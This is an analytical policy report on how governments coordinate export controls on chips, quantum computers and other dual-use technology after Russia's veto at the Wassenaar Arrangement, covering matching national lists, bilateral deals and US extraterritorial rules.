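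The strength of a veto depends on how willing a government is to bear the consequences of using it. The inspection rule was the status quo, and any one of the objectors could have preserved it, so a simple version of the veto theory would have wrongly predicted failure. Hovi and Sprinz describe a comparable episode in the EU in the 1980s, when Britain stood alone against a directive on large power plants after the other governments had compensated its former allies. Britain conceded despite the unanimity rule, as isolated states that value their relations with the others often do.

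India's bid for full membership failed in 2016 because China opposed it, and the United States could not easily isolate or persuade China. India was also asking for more than the exemption, which was a single decision. Membership would have given India a permanent veto, including over the application of its rival Pakistan. Adding a member with such different interests would have made every later decision harder, as Tsebelis's theory predicts.

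Russia's position at Wassenaar resembles China's in 2016 much more than Ireland's in 2008. Most of the other members have already imposed heavy sanctions on Russia, so they have little left to threaten it with.

### Would majority voting solve it?

Many international bodies allow decisions by majority vote. Hovi and Sprinz mention the International Whaling Commission, which can amend its main schedule by a three-quarters majority, and the convention on trade in endangered species, which can ban trade in a species by a two-thirds majority. In the late 1980s, EU governments could not agree on rules for catalytic converters in small cars until the decision rule changed from unanimity to majority voting.

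Russia could block a change to Wassenaar's voting rule, as it can any other change. Even under majority voting, an outvoted member could leave a new item out of its national law, whereas EU law binds governments that vote against it.

Under majority voting, members that now copy the list into their laws more or less automatically might stop doing so, partly because they could no longer block entries they find intolerable. If the 26 EU members voted together, they would have a simple majority of the 42 and need only two more votes for two-thirds. The United States, Japan and India would be unlikely to let such a group write their control lists, and would probably demand a right to opt out. Governments also tend to avoid voting even when the rules allow it. In a database of environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus makes up 47% of the formal decision rules but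 79% of the rules used in practice.

The stronger reply to the objection is that the veto doesn't stop states from doing what a vote would permit. Underdal later limited his law to "pivotal" states, those without which an agreement can't work. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change entered into force even though the United States had repudiated it. Russia has a formal veto over Wassenaar's common list, but it isn't a major exporter of chipmaking equipment, and the major exporters can control their exports without its permission.

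### What the members lose

Governments that act alone first lose uniformity, because each chooses its own wording, thresholds and starting date. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU has pointed out that smaller companies struggle with conflicting national rules. Until the Commission added the items to the common EU list in 2025, national differences also left a loophole inside the EU. Goods move freely between EU countries, so a product controlled in one could be sent to another that didn't control it and exported from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a Commission vice-president, warned of this in 2024.

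Members also lose some protection against undercutting. Wassenaar's notices about refused exports cover items on the common list. If Japan refuses to sell a quantum computer under a purely national control, it has no Wassenaar duty to tell the others, and a member that approves a similar sale has no duty to report it. Governments can share the information privately, but they have to arrange that themselves.

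Legitimacy is harder to measure. Real Instituto Elcano argues that consensus gives the regimes' guidelines more authority and sometimes leads members to apply them better. A list that Russia, India and South Africa have accepted is difficult to dismiss as a Western device for protecting Western firms. Many governments are already suspicious of export controls. In 2022 China proposed a UN General Assembly resolution criticising "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries and calling for universal, non-discriminatory agreements. It passed with 88 votes in favour, including those of Russia and South Africa, which both belong to three of the four regimes. It is uncertain how many non-members that now follow Wassenaar's list would adopt one written by Washington or Brussels.

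## Small groups with matching control lists

When a government controls quantum computers on its own, its companies lose sales to foreign competitors and its licences slow trade with allies. Several governments can reduce both problems by listing the same item and recognising each other's rules. *Equivalent controls* are national controls on the same item that another state accepts as matching its own, so that trade between the two needs no individual licence. A *small group*, which diplomats call a plurilateral arrangement, is a limited set of states that align their controls in this way without waiting for a wider regime.

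"Wassenaar minus one" now refers to cooperation among small groups of states with matching control lists. When the phrase appeared in 2024, it also covered plans to expel Russia or create a new regime. CSIS lists the less drastic option of leaving the Arrangement as it is and expanding licence-free trade among states with similar controls. In practice, governments have chosen this option. They have no new organisation or common voting rule, and each writes the controls into its own law.

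### The American offer of September 2024

The United States set the terms for much of this coordination in *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), a rule from the Commerce Department's export control agency that took effect on 6 September 2024.

The Bureau first added 18 entries to the American control list and revised nine others. Twenty-four entries, or parts of entries, fall under the new scheme. They cover quantum computers and the chips, amplifiers and refrigerators used with them, several kinds of chipmaking equipment, know-how for gate-all-around transistors, metal 3D printers, and coatings that protect engine parts from hot gases. Most of their codes have a 9 as the third character, as in 3A901, to distinguish them from items that a regime has agreed to control.

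The rule then requires a licence to send any of these items to any country, including close allies. A new licence exception, Implemented Export Controls (IEC), removes that requirement for countries that have adopted equivalent controls on the same item. The Bureau decides which countries qualify by checking whether the technical definitions and thresholds in their control lists align substantially with the American ones. It does not consider how those countries' governments decide on licence applications.

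Exporters to all other countries have to apply for a licence, and the Bureau reviews their applications in one of three ways:

- It presumes approval for the countries in its Country Group A:1, which consists of most Wassenaar members.
- It presumes denial for Country Groups D:1 and D:5, which include China and Russia.
- It decides case by case for the rest, considering whether the item might strengthen the armed forces of a D:1 or D:5 country or destabilise the region it is going to.

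A state can therefore get licence-free access to American products by adopting controls that match the American ones. The rule does not formally replace Wassenaar. The US export control statute still requires the government to try to add these items to the regime's list, and the Bureau acknowledges that duty in the rule.

### One chip, four destinations

Most quantum computers need to be extremely cold. Ordinary control chips stop working at about −40 °C, so engineers keep them outside the refrigerator and run cables to the qubits inside. With thousands of qubits, the cables become a serious obstacle, so companies are developing chips that work inside the refrigerator. Entry 3A901.a controls chips of the common CMOS type designed to operate at 4.5 kelvin (−268.65 °C) or colder.

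Suppose an American company wants to sell such a chip to university laboratories in Tokyo, Seoul, Singapore and Beijing. The Bureau's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), a table dated 2 December 2024, lists Japan as eligible for this item. The company can ship the chip to Tokyo without applying for a licence, and the laboratory there can pass it on to one in Germany, which is also eligible. South Korea isn't in the table, so a sale to Seoul needs a licence, which the Bureau would normally grant because South Korea is in group A:1. Singapore is in neither the table nor A:1, so the Bureau would examine that sale on its merits. It would almost certainly refuse a sale to Beijing.

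If the Tokyo laboratory also orders a very-low-temperature signal amplifier, controlled under 3A901.b, the company has to apply for a licence. Japan qualifies only for the chip. Eligibility varies a good deal from item to item, as these examples from the December 2024 table show:

| Item | Eligible countries besides the United States | Is Japan eligible? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | 14 | Yes |
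| Chips for very low temperatures | 13 | Yes |
| Gate-all-around transistor know-how | 13 | Yes |
| Refrigerators for quantum research | 6 | No |
| Metal 3D printers | 5 | No |
| Masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography | 5 | No |

Only Britain, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway qualified for everything. Quantum computers had the widest support, while 3D printers, which have many ordinary industrial buyers, had much less.

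The exception removes only the American requirement. Whether the Tokyo laboratory needs permission to send a Japanese chip to California depends on Japanese law. Full equivalence requires each government to recognise the other's controls.

The rule is also much looser on sharing technology within the United States than on exporting it. A company may employ a Chinese engineer to help design a chip that it could not ship to China. Foreign students on temporary visas earn more than half of American degrees in quantum science, and the Bureau judged that requiring a license for each of them would be devastating to the field. It therefore gave employers general permission to share controlled quantum technology with staff from D:1 and D:5 countries, provided that they report it every year.

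### How the EU added the blocked items

The European Commission had less legal freedom than the Bureau. Article 17(1) of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation allows it to amend the common list in line with commitments that member states have "accepted as members of the international non-proliferation regimes and export control arrangements". Until 2025 the Commission used this power to copy what the regimes had adopted. It was unclear whether the power also covered a proposal that Russia had vetoed.

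A Commission white paper of January 2024 had already identified Article 17(1) as a possible route for blocked items, according to Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list*. On 23 May 2025, the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission based its *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), usually cited as Delegated Regulation 2025/2003, on that notice. In the explanatory memorandum, the Commission reads Article 17(1) as covering commitments that states have made as Wassenaar members, even if the Arrangement has not yet added the items to its list. The Commission adopted the regulation on 8 September 2025, and it came into force on 15 November.

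*EU updates dual-use control list*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, calls the new items the "500" series. A quantum computer has the code 4A506 in the EU and 4A906 in the United States.

The Commission's reading is open to challenge. A commitment that a state has accepted "as a member" of a regime most naturally means one that the regime has adopted, and Wassenaar had not adopted these. If a joint declaration is enough, the member states can enlarge the Commission's power whenever they all agree to. Cyprus is also a problem, because it doesn't belong to Wassenaar and so can't have accepted anything as a member. That may be why the member states' message includes the word "also".

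The reading is still defensible. Article 17(1) refers to what states have accepted, not to what a regime has decided, and Wassenaar commitments have always been political promises that each government carries out itself. The European Parliament and the Council of member governments, whose legislative powers are at stake, also let the usual objection period pass without blocking the regulation, as ESU's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, a University of Liège summary, shows. A company refused a licence for a quantum computer could still challenge the reading in court.

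This route has two limits. The Commission relied on the agreement of every member state, so a single EU government could probably stop a future addition. The EU has in effect replaced the consent of 42 governments with that of 27, which helps a great deal when Russia objects but not when an EU member does. The route also seems to work only for items already raised at Wassenaar. Ghebregergis, Lorello and Agius (2026), in *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026*, stress how little room the regulation gives the Commission to introduce controls on its own. They expect the EU's evaluation of the regulation to consider faster ways of acting alone. Some Swedish industry associations have asked for an EU export control regime separate from Wassenaar.

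The Commission has since used the method again. Its September 2026 update, Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, has been in force since 20 November, according to AEB. It includes equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium on chips, for making and inspecting extreme ultraviolet masks, and for cleaning single wafers. It also expands the entry on integrated circuits and adds 3D printing with energetic materials, which include explosives and propellants. AEB lists the chipmaking tools under 3B501 and the circuits under 3A501, both in the "500" series. The Commission's power to amend the list initially ran for five years from September 2021, and in July 2026 the Commission said there was a clear need for another five.

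### Britain and Japan

Britain writes its own list, so it didn't need a theory like the Commission's. It put export controls on quantum computers, chip technology and 3D printers in the spring of 2024. On 3 November 2026 the government laid further regulations before Parliament, which were due to come into force on 1 December. According to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), a blog's copy of the official notice, some of the changes carry out what the regimes agreed in 2025. Others update controls on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials under Britain's "wider international commitments", which the notice doesn't identify. Britain was no faster than the EU this time, as its regulations were due to come into force eleven days after the EU's update took effect.

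Britain has also changed how it decides which countries to trust. A new general licence lets exporters ship many dual-use items without individual permission to countries including South Korea, Singapore, Chile and Uruguay. *The UK's new consolidated dual-use open general export licence*, a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, observes that the permitted destinations no longer match the membership of the four regimes. Singapore belongs to none of them, but it has a strong export control law and a trade agreement with Britain.

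Japan extended its controls on semiconductors, quantum computing and scanning electron microscopes in September 2024, two days after the American rule took effect. CSIS reports that Japan described the purpose as supplementing Wassenaar. Japan had already restricted some chipmaking equipment after talks with Washington, and it qualified for the American exception on certain etching machines from the first day.

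Lists are only part of the Japanese approach. In an interim report in April 2024, the economy ministry, METI, said the export control framework was "at a turning point" and recommended relying more on checks of the buyer. It proposed narrowing the range of listed items, giving exporters clearer warning signs to look for, and strengthening catch-all controls on unlisted items that could end up in conventional weapons. This approach depends less on agreed thresholds, so a veto over the common list harms it less. But it requires companies and officials to find out what a buyer intends, which is much harder than measuring a product. METI also suggested working with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines, which are not Wassenaar members.

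At least 33 of the Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members control some or all of the blocked items. They include the 26 EU countries in the Arrangement, which are bound by the EU's 2025 regulation, as well as Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway and the United States. The remaining nine are Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine, some of which may have similar controls in their own laws. The name "Wassenaar minus one" therefore slightly overstates participation, since up to eight members besides Russia may be missing.

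### Pax Silica and groups that offer access

Countries that restrict exports together each give up some sales, which is worthwhile only if the other suppliers do the same. A group can instead offer its members benefits such as investment, reliable supplies or a share in a new industry. These benefits give governments a reason to join, but joining doesn't restrict their exports.

Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, is mainly a group of this second kind. It covers critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure, and it encourages its members to invest in one another and depend less on vulnerable suppliers. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven signatories of its declaration at the launch in December 2025: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South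 Korea and the United States. The EU signed in June 2026, and by August there were 25 signatories. The AI Opportunity Statement, another 2026 text, is about widening access to AI and had 35 signatories by August.

The Pax Silica declaration is a framework for cooperation. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes the signature as a commitment to work with partners on AI and supply chain security, which the Commission expects to create new opportunities for European business. Neither this account nor ITIF's mentions any duty to put an item on a control list, adopt a particular threshold, refuse a buyer or tell other members about refusals. Signing also does not appear to exempt signatories from American licensing.

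This helps explain why so many governments could join within months. The founders included Israel and Singapore, even though neither belongs to Wassenaar. They also included South Korea, which, like Singapore, had not appeared in the American table of equivalent controls a year earlier. But signing is weak evidence that a government would turn down a profitable sale to China, because the declaration doesn't seem to include such a commitment.

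The American licence exception combines the two approaches by giving access to states that restrict. How well that works depends on how much buyers gain from the access. South Korean buyers already enjoy a presumption of approval, so equivalent controls would save them mostly time and paperwork. Singaporean buyers face more uncertainty and would gain more. The reward is smallest for close allies, many of which might have adopted the controls anyway, and larger for states whose cooperation Washington can't take for granted. Pax Silica could give such states a bigger reason to adopt controls if its benefits depended on them, but that would probably also make the group smaller.

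### How well matching lists replace a regime

One objection is that the lists will drift apart. Hogan Lovells notes that at least seven member states had national lists before the EU acted. The common EU list has removed much of the resulting variation, but not all of it. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Global Sanctions, 2026) describes another compilation of national lists, which the Commission published in July 2026. Article 10(1) of the Dual-Use Regulation allows, but does not oblige, a member state to require a licence for an item on another member's national list.

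Differences between control lists are harder to correct when they arise between continents. The blocked proposal on advanced chips has a higher threshold than the American rules, so a government that adopted the Wassenaar text would not control some chips that the United States considers sensitive. The American exception limits the effect of such differences because it applies item by item. If Japan's entry on one product differs from the American one, Japan loses recognition for that product but keeps it for the others, which gives it a modest incentive to close the gap.

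A better reason to expect the lists to stay close is that most of their text came from the same Wassenaar discussions. The American cuts to travel and contact in 2025 could weaken those discussions, however. DigitalEurope, which represents the European technology industry, has asked for expert groups on individual technologies and for coordination with the United States.

A more serious weakness is that governments acting outside Wassenaar lose its exchange of information about refused sales, and matching lists don't restore it. The American test of equivalence doesn't require partners to report the sales they refuse, so a buyer whom Japan turns away can still approach a supplier in Canada. This gap has largely closed within the EU, where the Dual-Use Regulation requires national authorities to share refusals and to consult each other before approving an essentially identical sale. Since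 November 2025, these requirements have also covered the blocked items.

The EU, the United States, Britain and Japan have no comparable public duty to tell each other about refused licences. Their officials probably share some cases informally, which helps with buyers that everyone already suspects but less with an unfamiliar trading company that one licensing office happened to investigate. This would be fairly easy to fix, because governments that already accept each other's thresholds could agree to exchange refusals without renegotiating what to control.

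The group's legitimacy among outsiders is harder to repair. The 14 countries that had qualified for the American exception by December 2024 were all in Europe except Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand. India, Türkiye, Mexico and South Africa help decide what goes on Wassenaar's list, but they had no say in which of their controls Washington would count as equivalent.

Supporters can answer that the offer is open to any state that meets technical conditions, whereas joining Wassenaar requires the consent of all its members, including Russia. Britain's decision to trust Singapore shows that a country outside the regimes can earn recognition. But the states that already agree set these conditions. CSIS cites an estimate that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict controls and nearly 150 have weak oversight. If that is roughly right, matching lists mostly bring together the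 governments that were easiest to persuade.

European governments have worried most that a small group will turn into an alliance against China. The American rule gives them some grounds for this, since it includes a presumption that sales to China should be refused. The EU's list, however, names no country, and a European exporter needs a licence to send a listed quantum computer to Brazil just as it does for China. A state can also qualify for the American exception without promising to refuse sales to anyone. France could adopt the US definition of a quantum computer, qualify, and then license a sale that Washington would have blocked.

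That freedom makes equivalent controls acceptable to governments that don't want a confrontation with Beijing, but it also limits what the controls achieve. Matching lists guarantee that each government reviews a sale, but the governments can still reach different decisions. The states that sanctioned Russia agreed on the target as well as the goods, while the members of these small groups have no such agreement about China. CSIS warns that Washington may return to unilateral measures with effects abroad if its partners don't adopt equivalent controls. Washington could do the same if they adopt the controls and then approve the sales. When the United States wanted particular machines kept out of China, it negotiated directly with the governments whose companies made them instead of relying on matching lists.

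## One-to-one deals

A *bilateral deal* is an agreement between two governments about what one of them will restrict, or what it will let the other buy. No third country can veto it. The two governments can keep the terms secret, offer another partner different ones, and tie them to unrelated matters such as farm exports or investment. In a small group, by contrast, every member faces the same terms, and the United States published the terms of its 2024 licence exception.

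Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica* separates America's partners into allies, which help build the technology, and clients, which may buy it on conditions that Washington sets. Washington has made deals with both, and with China, its main rival. It pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines, and it gave the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia access to AI chips in return for safeguards. Washington and Beijing each agreed to suspend some of their controls.

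### Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. American manufacturers lost sales, but Chinese factories could still buy from Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron and from the Dutch company ASML, which has a near-monopoly on lithography machines. The Biden administration pressed both governments to adopt similar rules, and in late January 2023 officials from the three countries reached an understanding in Washington. They published no text, so outsiders know the terms mainly from the laws that followed. The arrangement works much like two bilateral deals, because the Netherlands and Japan each wrote their own rules on their own schedule.

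Since 23 July 2023, Japan has required a licence to export 23 types of equipment for cleaning, coating, heating, printing, etching and inspecting wafers. The rules do not single out any country, but Japan allows simpler procedures for exports to 42 countries and regions, and China is not one of them.

The Dutch rules followed on 1 September. They cover some machines that deposit thin layers, and the more advanced immersion lithography machines, which print finer features by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet machines already needed a licence, and ASML has never shipped one to China.

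The Dutch list then grew in steps. In October 2023 Washington extended its own controls to two older immersion models that the Dutch rules left out. The Netherlands added them in September 2024, so ASML now asks The Hague instead of Washington for permission to export them. The Dutch added more measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

The governments still disagree about how much of the Chinese market to close. The Dutch and Japanese rules require a licence, which each government is free to grant. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, as Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would push allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment or face American restrictions. It would also bar ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers already own, which would affect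 existing factories as well as new ones because the machines need regular maintenance and spare parts.

According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026), the MATCH Act targets immersion machines and would give allies 150 days to align their controls. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Japan would face the same demand, since the bill covers allies in general and Japanese companies also supply Chinese chipmakers.

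Dutch ministers went to Washington twice in a short period to discuss the MATCH Act. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was mainly irritated after his talks in June, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November the government formally rejected the bill on grounds of sovereignty (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It called the bill's reach over ASML's Chinese sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026), and Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". The bill's supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress was due to take up in December, and the Dutch cabinet is preparing in case the MATCH Act passes.

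### AI chips for the Gulf

Since 2023 American companies have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to the Gulf states, partly because officials feared that the chips would reach China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have set chip quotas for most countries. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, just as the president began a tour of the Gulf. Gulf governments now negotiate their own terms.

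The United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025. Reuters reported that the two governments had a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, only about a third of its reported yearly share. It approved the same quantity for Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, and required both companies to meet security and reporting conditions.

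When Saudi Arabia and the United States signed a partnership on AI in November 2025, Saudi Arabia raised its pledged investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. Nvidia had already announced in May that it would sell 18,000 GB300 chips to the Saudi AI company Humain in a first sale, and several hundred thousand more chips over five years.

Announcements and licences show what companies may ship, but there is much less public evidence of what they have delivered. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had installed the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE and had licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. There is no comparable public count for G42 or Humain.

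In July 2026 Washington went much further for the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The rule, which specifies no quantities, also covers G42, its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

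The safeguards depend mainly on who receives the chips. Every end user has to be on the approved list, so an American supplier still needs a licence to ship chips to G42 for an unlisted Emirati firm. State-owned corporations don't qualify as government agencies. The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and unless they have become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep it. The law firm Steptoe warns exporters in *Department of Commerce upgrades the UAE to favorable export control status* that G42 and Core42 are the only Emirati companies on the list, and that their approval covers chips but not the other goods the rule frees.

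The UAE belongs to none of the four regimes, yet the rule moves it into Country Group A:5, whose members can receive many sensitive goods without individual licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the change partly by the UAE's export control system and the presence of an American export control officer there. It also cites Emirati help in the war with Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, neither of which has anything to do with how well the UAE guards the chips. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* described the chip access as a reward for that help.

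The July rule gave Saudi Arabia no comparable status. Qatar may have negotiated a third set of terms. iFynx's *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a technology company's blog post, reports that Qatar can import up to 300,000 chips through 2028, with 100,000 for the Qatari company Qai and the rest for data centres under American operators. If that is right, Qai's share is a third, compared with the fifth reported for G42. But the source is weak, and Washington has not published the details.

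### The truce between the United States and China

On 29 September 2025 the United States issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own. Ten days later, China announced much wider controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and other products. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, and each government then suspended its new measure for a year.

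The law firm Blank Rome's alert *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* links the American suspension to the Chinese one. China also promised general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion*. As part of the same bargain, China committed to buying 25 million tonnes of American soybeans and made a separate pledge on other crops and foods.

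The truce was due to expire in November 2026, but the two governments have extended it for two months:

| Suspended measure | Suspension originally ran to | Suspension now runs to |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 rare earth controls | November 2026 | January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to 16 American entities | November 2026 | January 2027 |
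| China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

The American dates come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) and its successor, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The Chinese dates come from AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and two reports by the state news agency Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) and *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

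A suspension doesn't necessarily restore free trade. Chinese companies that want to sell dual-use items to the 16 American entities still have to apply for a licence, though the ministry no longer refuses every application. The truce also left in place the narrower rare earth controls that China introduced in April 2025 and the long-standing American restrictions on advanced chips.

Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026 without turning the truce into a lasting agreement. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open at their November meeting. Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. The Affiliates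 Rule will return automatically unless Washington extends its suspension again.

### Are deals faster and better enforced?

Two governments can act faster than Wassenaar's 42. Japan's controls took effect about six months after the understanding with Washington and the Dutch ones after about seven, whereas Wassenaar still had not adopted the main proposals on chipmaking machines after its December 2025 plenary. But some deals take longer to carry out. The rule that removed the licence requirement for the UAE came fourteen months after its framework with the United States, longer than the EU took to adopt Wassenaar's 2025 decisions. The Netherlands was still adding equipment to its controls two years after its understanding with Washington.

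Separate deals are also poorly suited to covering every supplier. Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the United States must rally its partners to keep critical machines from China. When Washington bargains with them one at a time, each has a reason to wait and see what the others concede.

Deals have a clearer advantage in enforcement. No regime can punish a member that ignores its commitments, but the United States can let G42's approval lapse or take any recipient off the list. It also has an official in the UAE who can check on sensitive goods. However, the US government also wants Emirati investment and military help, and no outside body checks its judgement of Emirati compliance.

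The truce shows how a government can tolerate a partner's failure to keep its promises. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was meeting its soybean commitment but falling short on other American farm products, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He announced the truce's extension anyway. The threat to restore the Affiliates Rule probably helps to keep China from reviving its own controls, but it has not made China keep every promise.

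### Leverage, reversal and trading security rules

A government can get a deal only if it has something the other side needs. The Gulf states need American chips, and Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, describes their plans as a huge bet on one company, Nvidia. The United States needs Chinese minerals. Real Instituto Elcano puts China's share of rare earths at 69% of mining and almost 90% of refining, which helps explain why the Affiliates Rule lasted only six weeks. Most members of the regimes have no comparable leverage, so bilateral deals give them less influence than a consensus rule does.

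Washington can also weaken its leverage by using it. Real Instituto Elcano suggests that Washington prefers to deal with European governments separately because a fragmented Europe is easier to manage. The MATCH Act has instead led the Dutch cabinet to work with Brussels on its response. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that members of the Dutch parliament have warned Congress directly and that Prime Minister Rob Jetten is seeking European support.

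Deals are easy to reverse, which hurts companies. A manufacturer that depends on Chinese gallium can count on buying it only until late January. The Commerce Department wrote the UAE's new status into a rule without first asking for public comment, and a later administration could remove it the same way. Wassenaar members, by contrast, can hardly remove an entry once they have adopted it. Being able to withdraw access quickly would be useful if chips sent to the Gulf turned up in China.

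The most serious objection is that deals turn security rules into things to trade. If a government suspends a control in return for minerals and soybeans, others may doubt that it needed the control for security. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage. But they were speaking to a state-run newspaper, and China had used its own mineral controls in the same way.

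The rule Washington suspended was only a month old when the presidents met, and the older controls on advanced chips were not part of the exchange. But in December 2025 the United States also agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a chip it had previously withheld. Real Instituto Elcano sees this as a concession to Nvidia rather than to Xi. If so, domestic companies can bargain over security rules, just as foreign governments can. The decision also makes it harder for Washington to ask the Dutch to give up their own sales to China.

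## Rules that apply one country's law abroad

An *extraterritorial rule* is a national rule that governs transactions outside that nation's territory. American export law contains several, which sometimes let the United States stop a Dutch sale without Dutch consent. These rules depend on the product rather than the seller, so an item with a close enough connection to the United States is covered anywhere, even when one foreign company sells it to another. China has begun to write similar rules for its own minerals.

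The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the American rules. It has no police powers in Taiwan or Germany, but it can fine companies that break the rules and bar Americans from supplying them. Few technology companies can manage without American software, machinery or customers, so most comply.

### Four ways to reach a foreign sale

The simplest method is to control re-exports. An American item remains under American law after it leaves the country, however often it changes hands. If a dealer in Singapore buys AI servers made in Texas and wants to sell them to a company in Shenzhen, the dealer needs the same American licence the manufacturer would have needed to ship them there directly. BIS deals with the dealer and does not depend on a promise from the importing government, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules do.

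A foreign product can also come under American law because of the American parts inside it. Under the *de minimis rule*, this depends on how much of the product's value is controlled content, which BIS defines as American parts, software or technology that would need a licence if shipped to the same destination on their own. For most destinations, including China, the product is covered if that share is above 25%. For a few embargoed countries, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10%.

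Suppose a German company sells a measuring instrument for $100, of which $30 is controlled American content. The company then replaces one of the American parts with a Japanese one, cutting the controlled content to $20.

| Controlled US content in a $100 product | Sale to China (limit 25%) | Sale to Iran (limit 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | US law applies | US law applies |
| $20 | US law does not apply | US law applies |

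After the redesign, the instrument's parts no longer bring the sale to China under American law. Even with the $30 version, the company might not need a licence, but it would have to check whether BIS requires one for that instrument, buyer and use. The same part can count towards the limit for one destination and not for another, so the company has to repeat the calculation for each country it sells to.

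BIS has abolished the limit for some products. In October 2023 it did so for the two older ASML immersion machines that the Dutch rules did not yet cover, when a buyer wanted them for making advanced chips. A single controlled American part was then enough to bring a machine bought for that purpose under American law.

The *foreign direct product rule* covers certain items made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, even if they contain nothing American. The item must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. The seller must also know that the item is going to a destination or company that the rule covers.

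BIS used this rule effectively against the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. In 2019 it required a licence for American exports to Huawei, but the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could still make chips that Huawei designed. In 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment or software. Every advanced factory depended on these, so TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. The disk-drive maker Seagate kept supplying Huawei, and in 2023 it agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million drives without licences.

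Another version of the rule, from 2022, covers advanced AI chips. It matters because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and many of them never pass through the United States. This version originally applied only to chips bound for certain groups of countries, but since January 2025 it has applied worldwide.

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) extended the method to foreign chipmaking machines going to China. It exempted exports from more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which had already written their own controls. Allies could therefore see that adopting their own controls might spare their companies from American ones.

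The fourth method is to name companies. The Entity List contains foreign companies and organisations that need a licence to receive items under American law, and BIS refuses most applications for many of them. A listed company can easily evade the list by buying through a legally separate subsidiary, which BIS does not automatically treat as listed.

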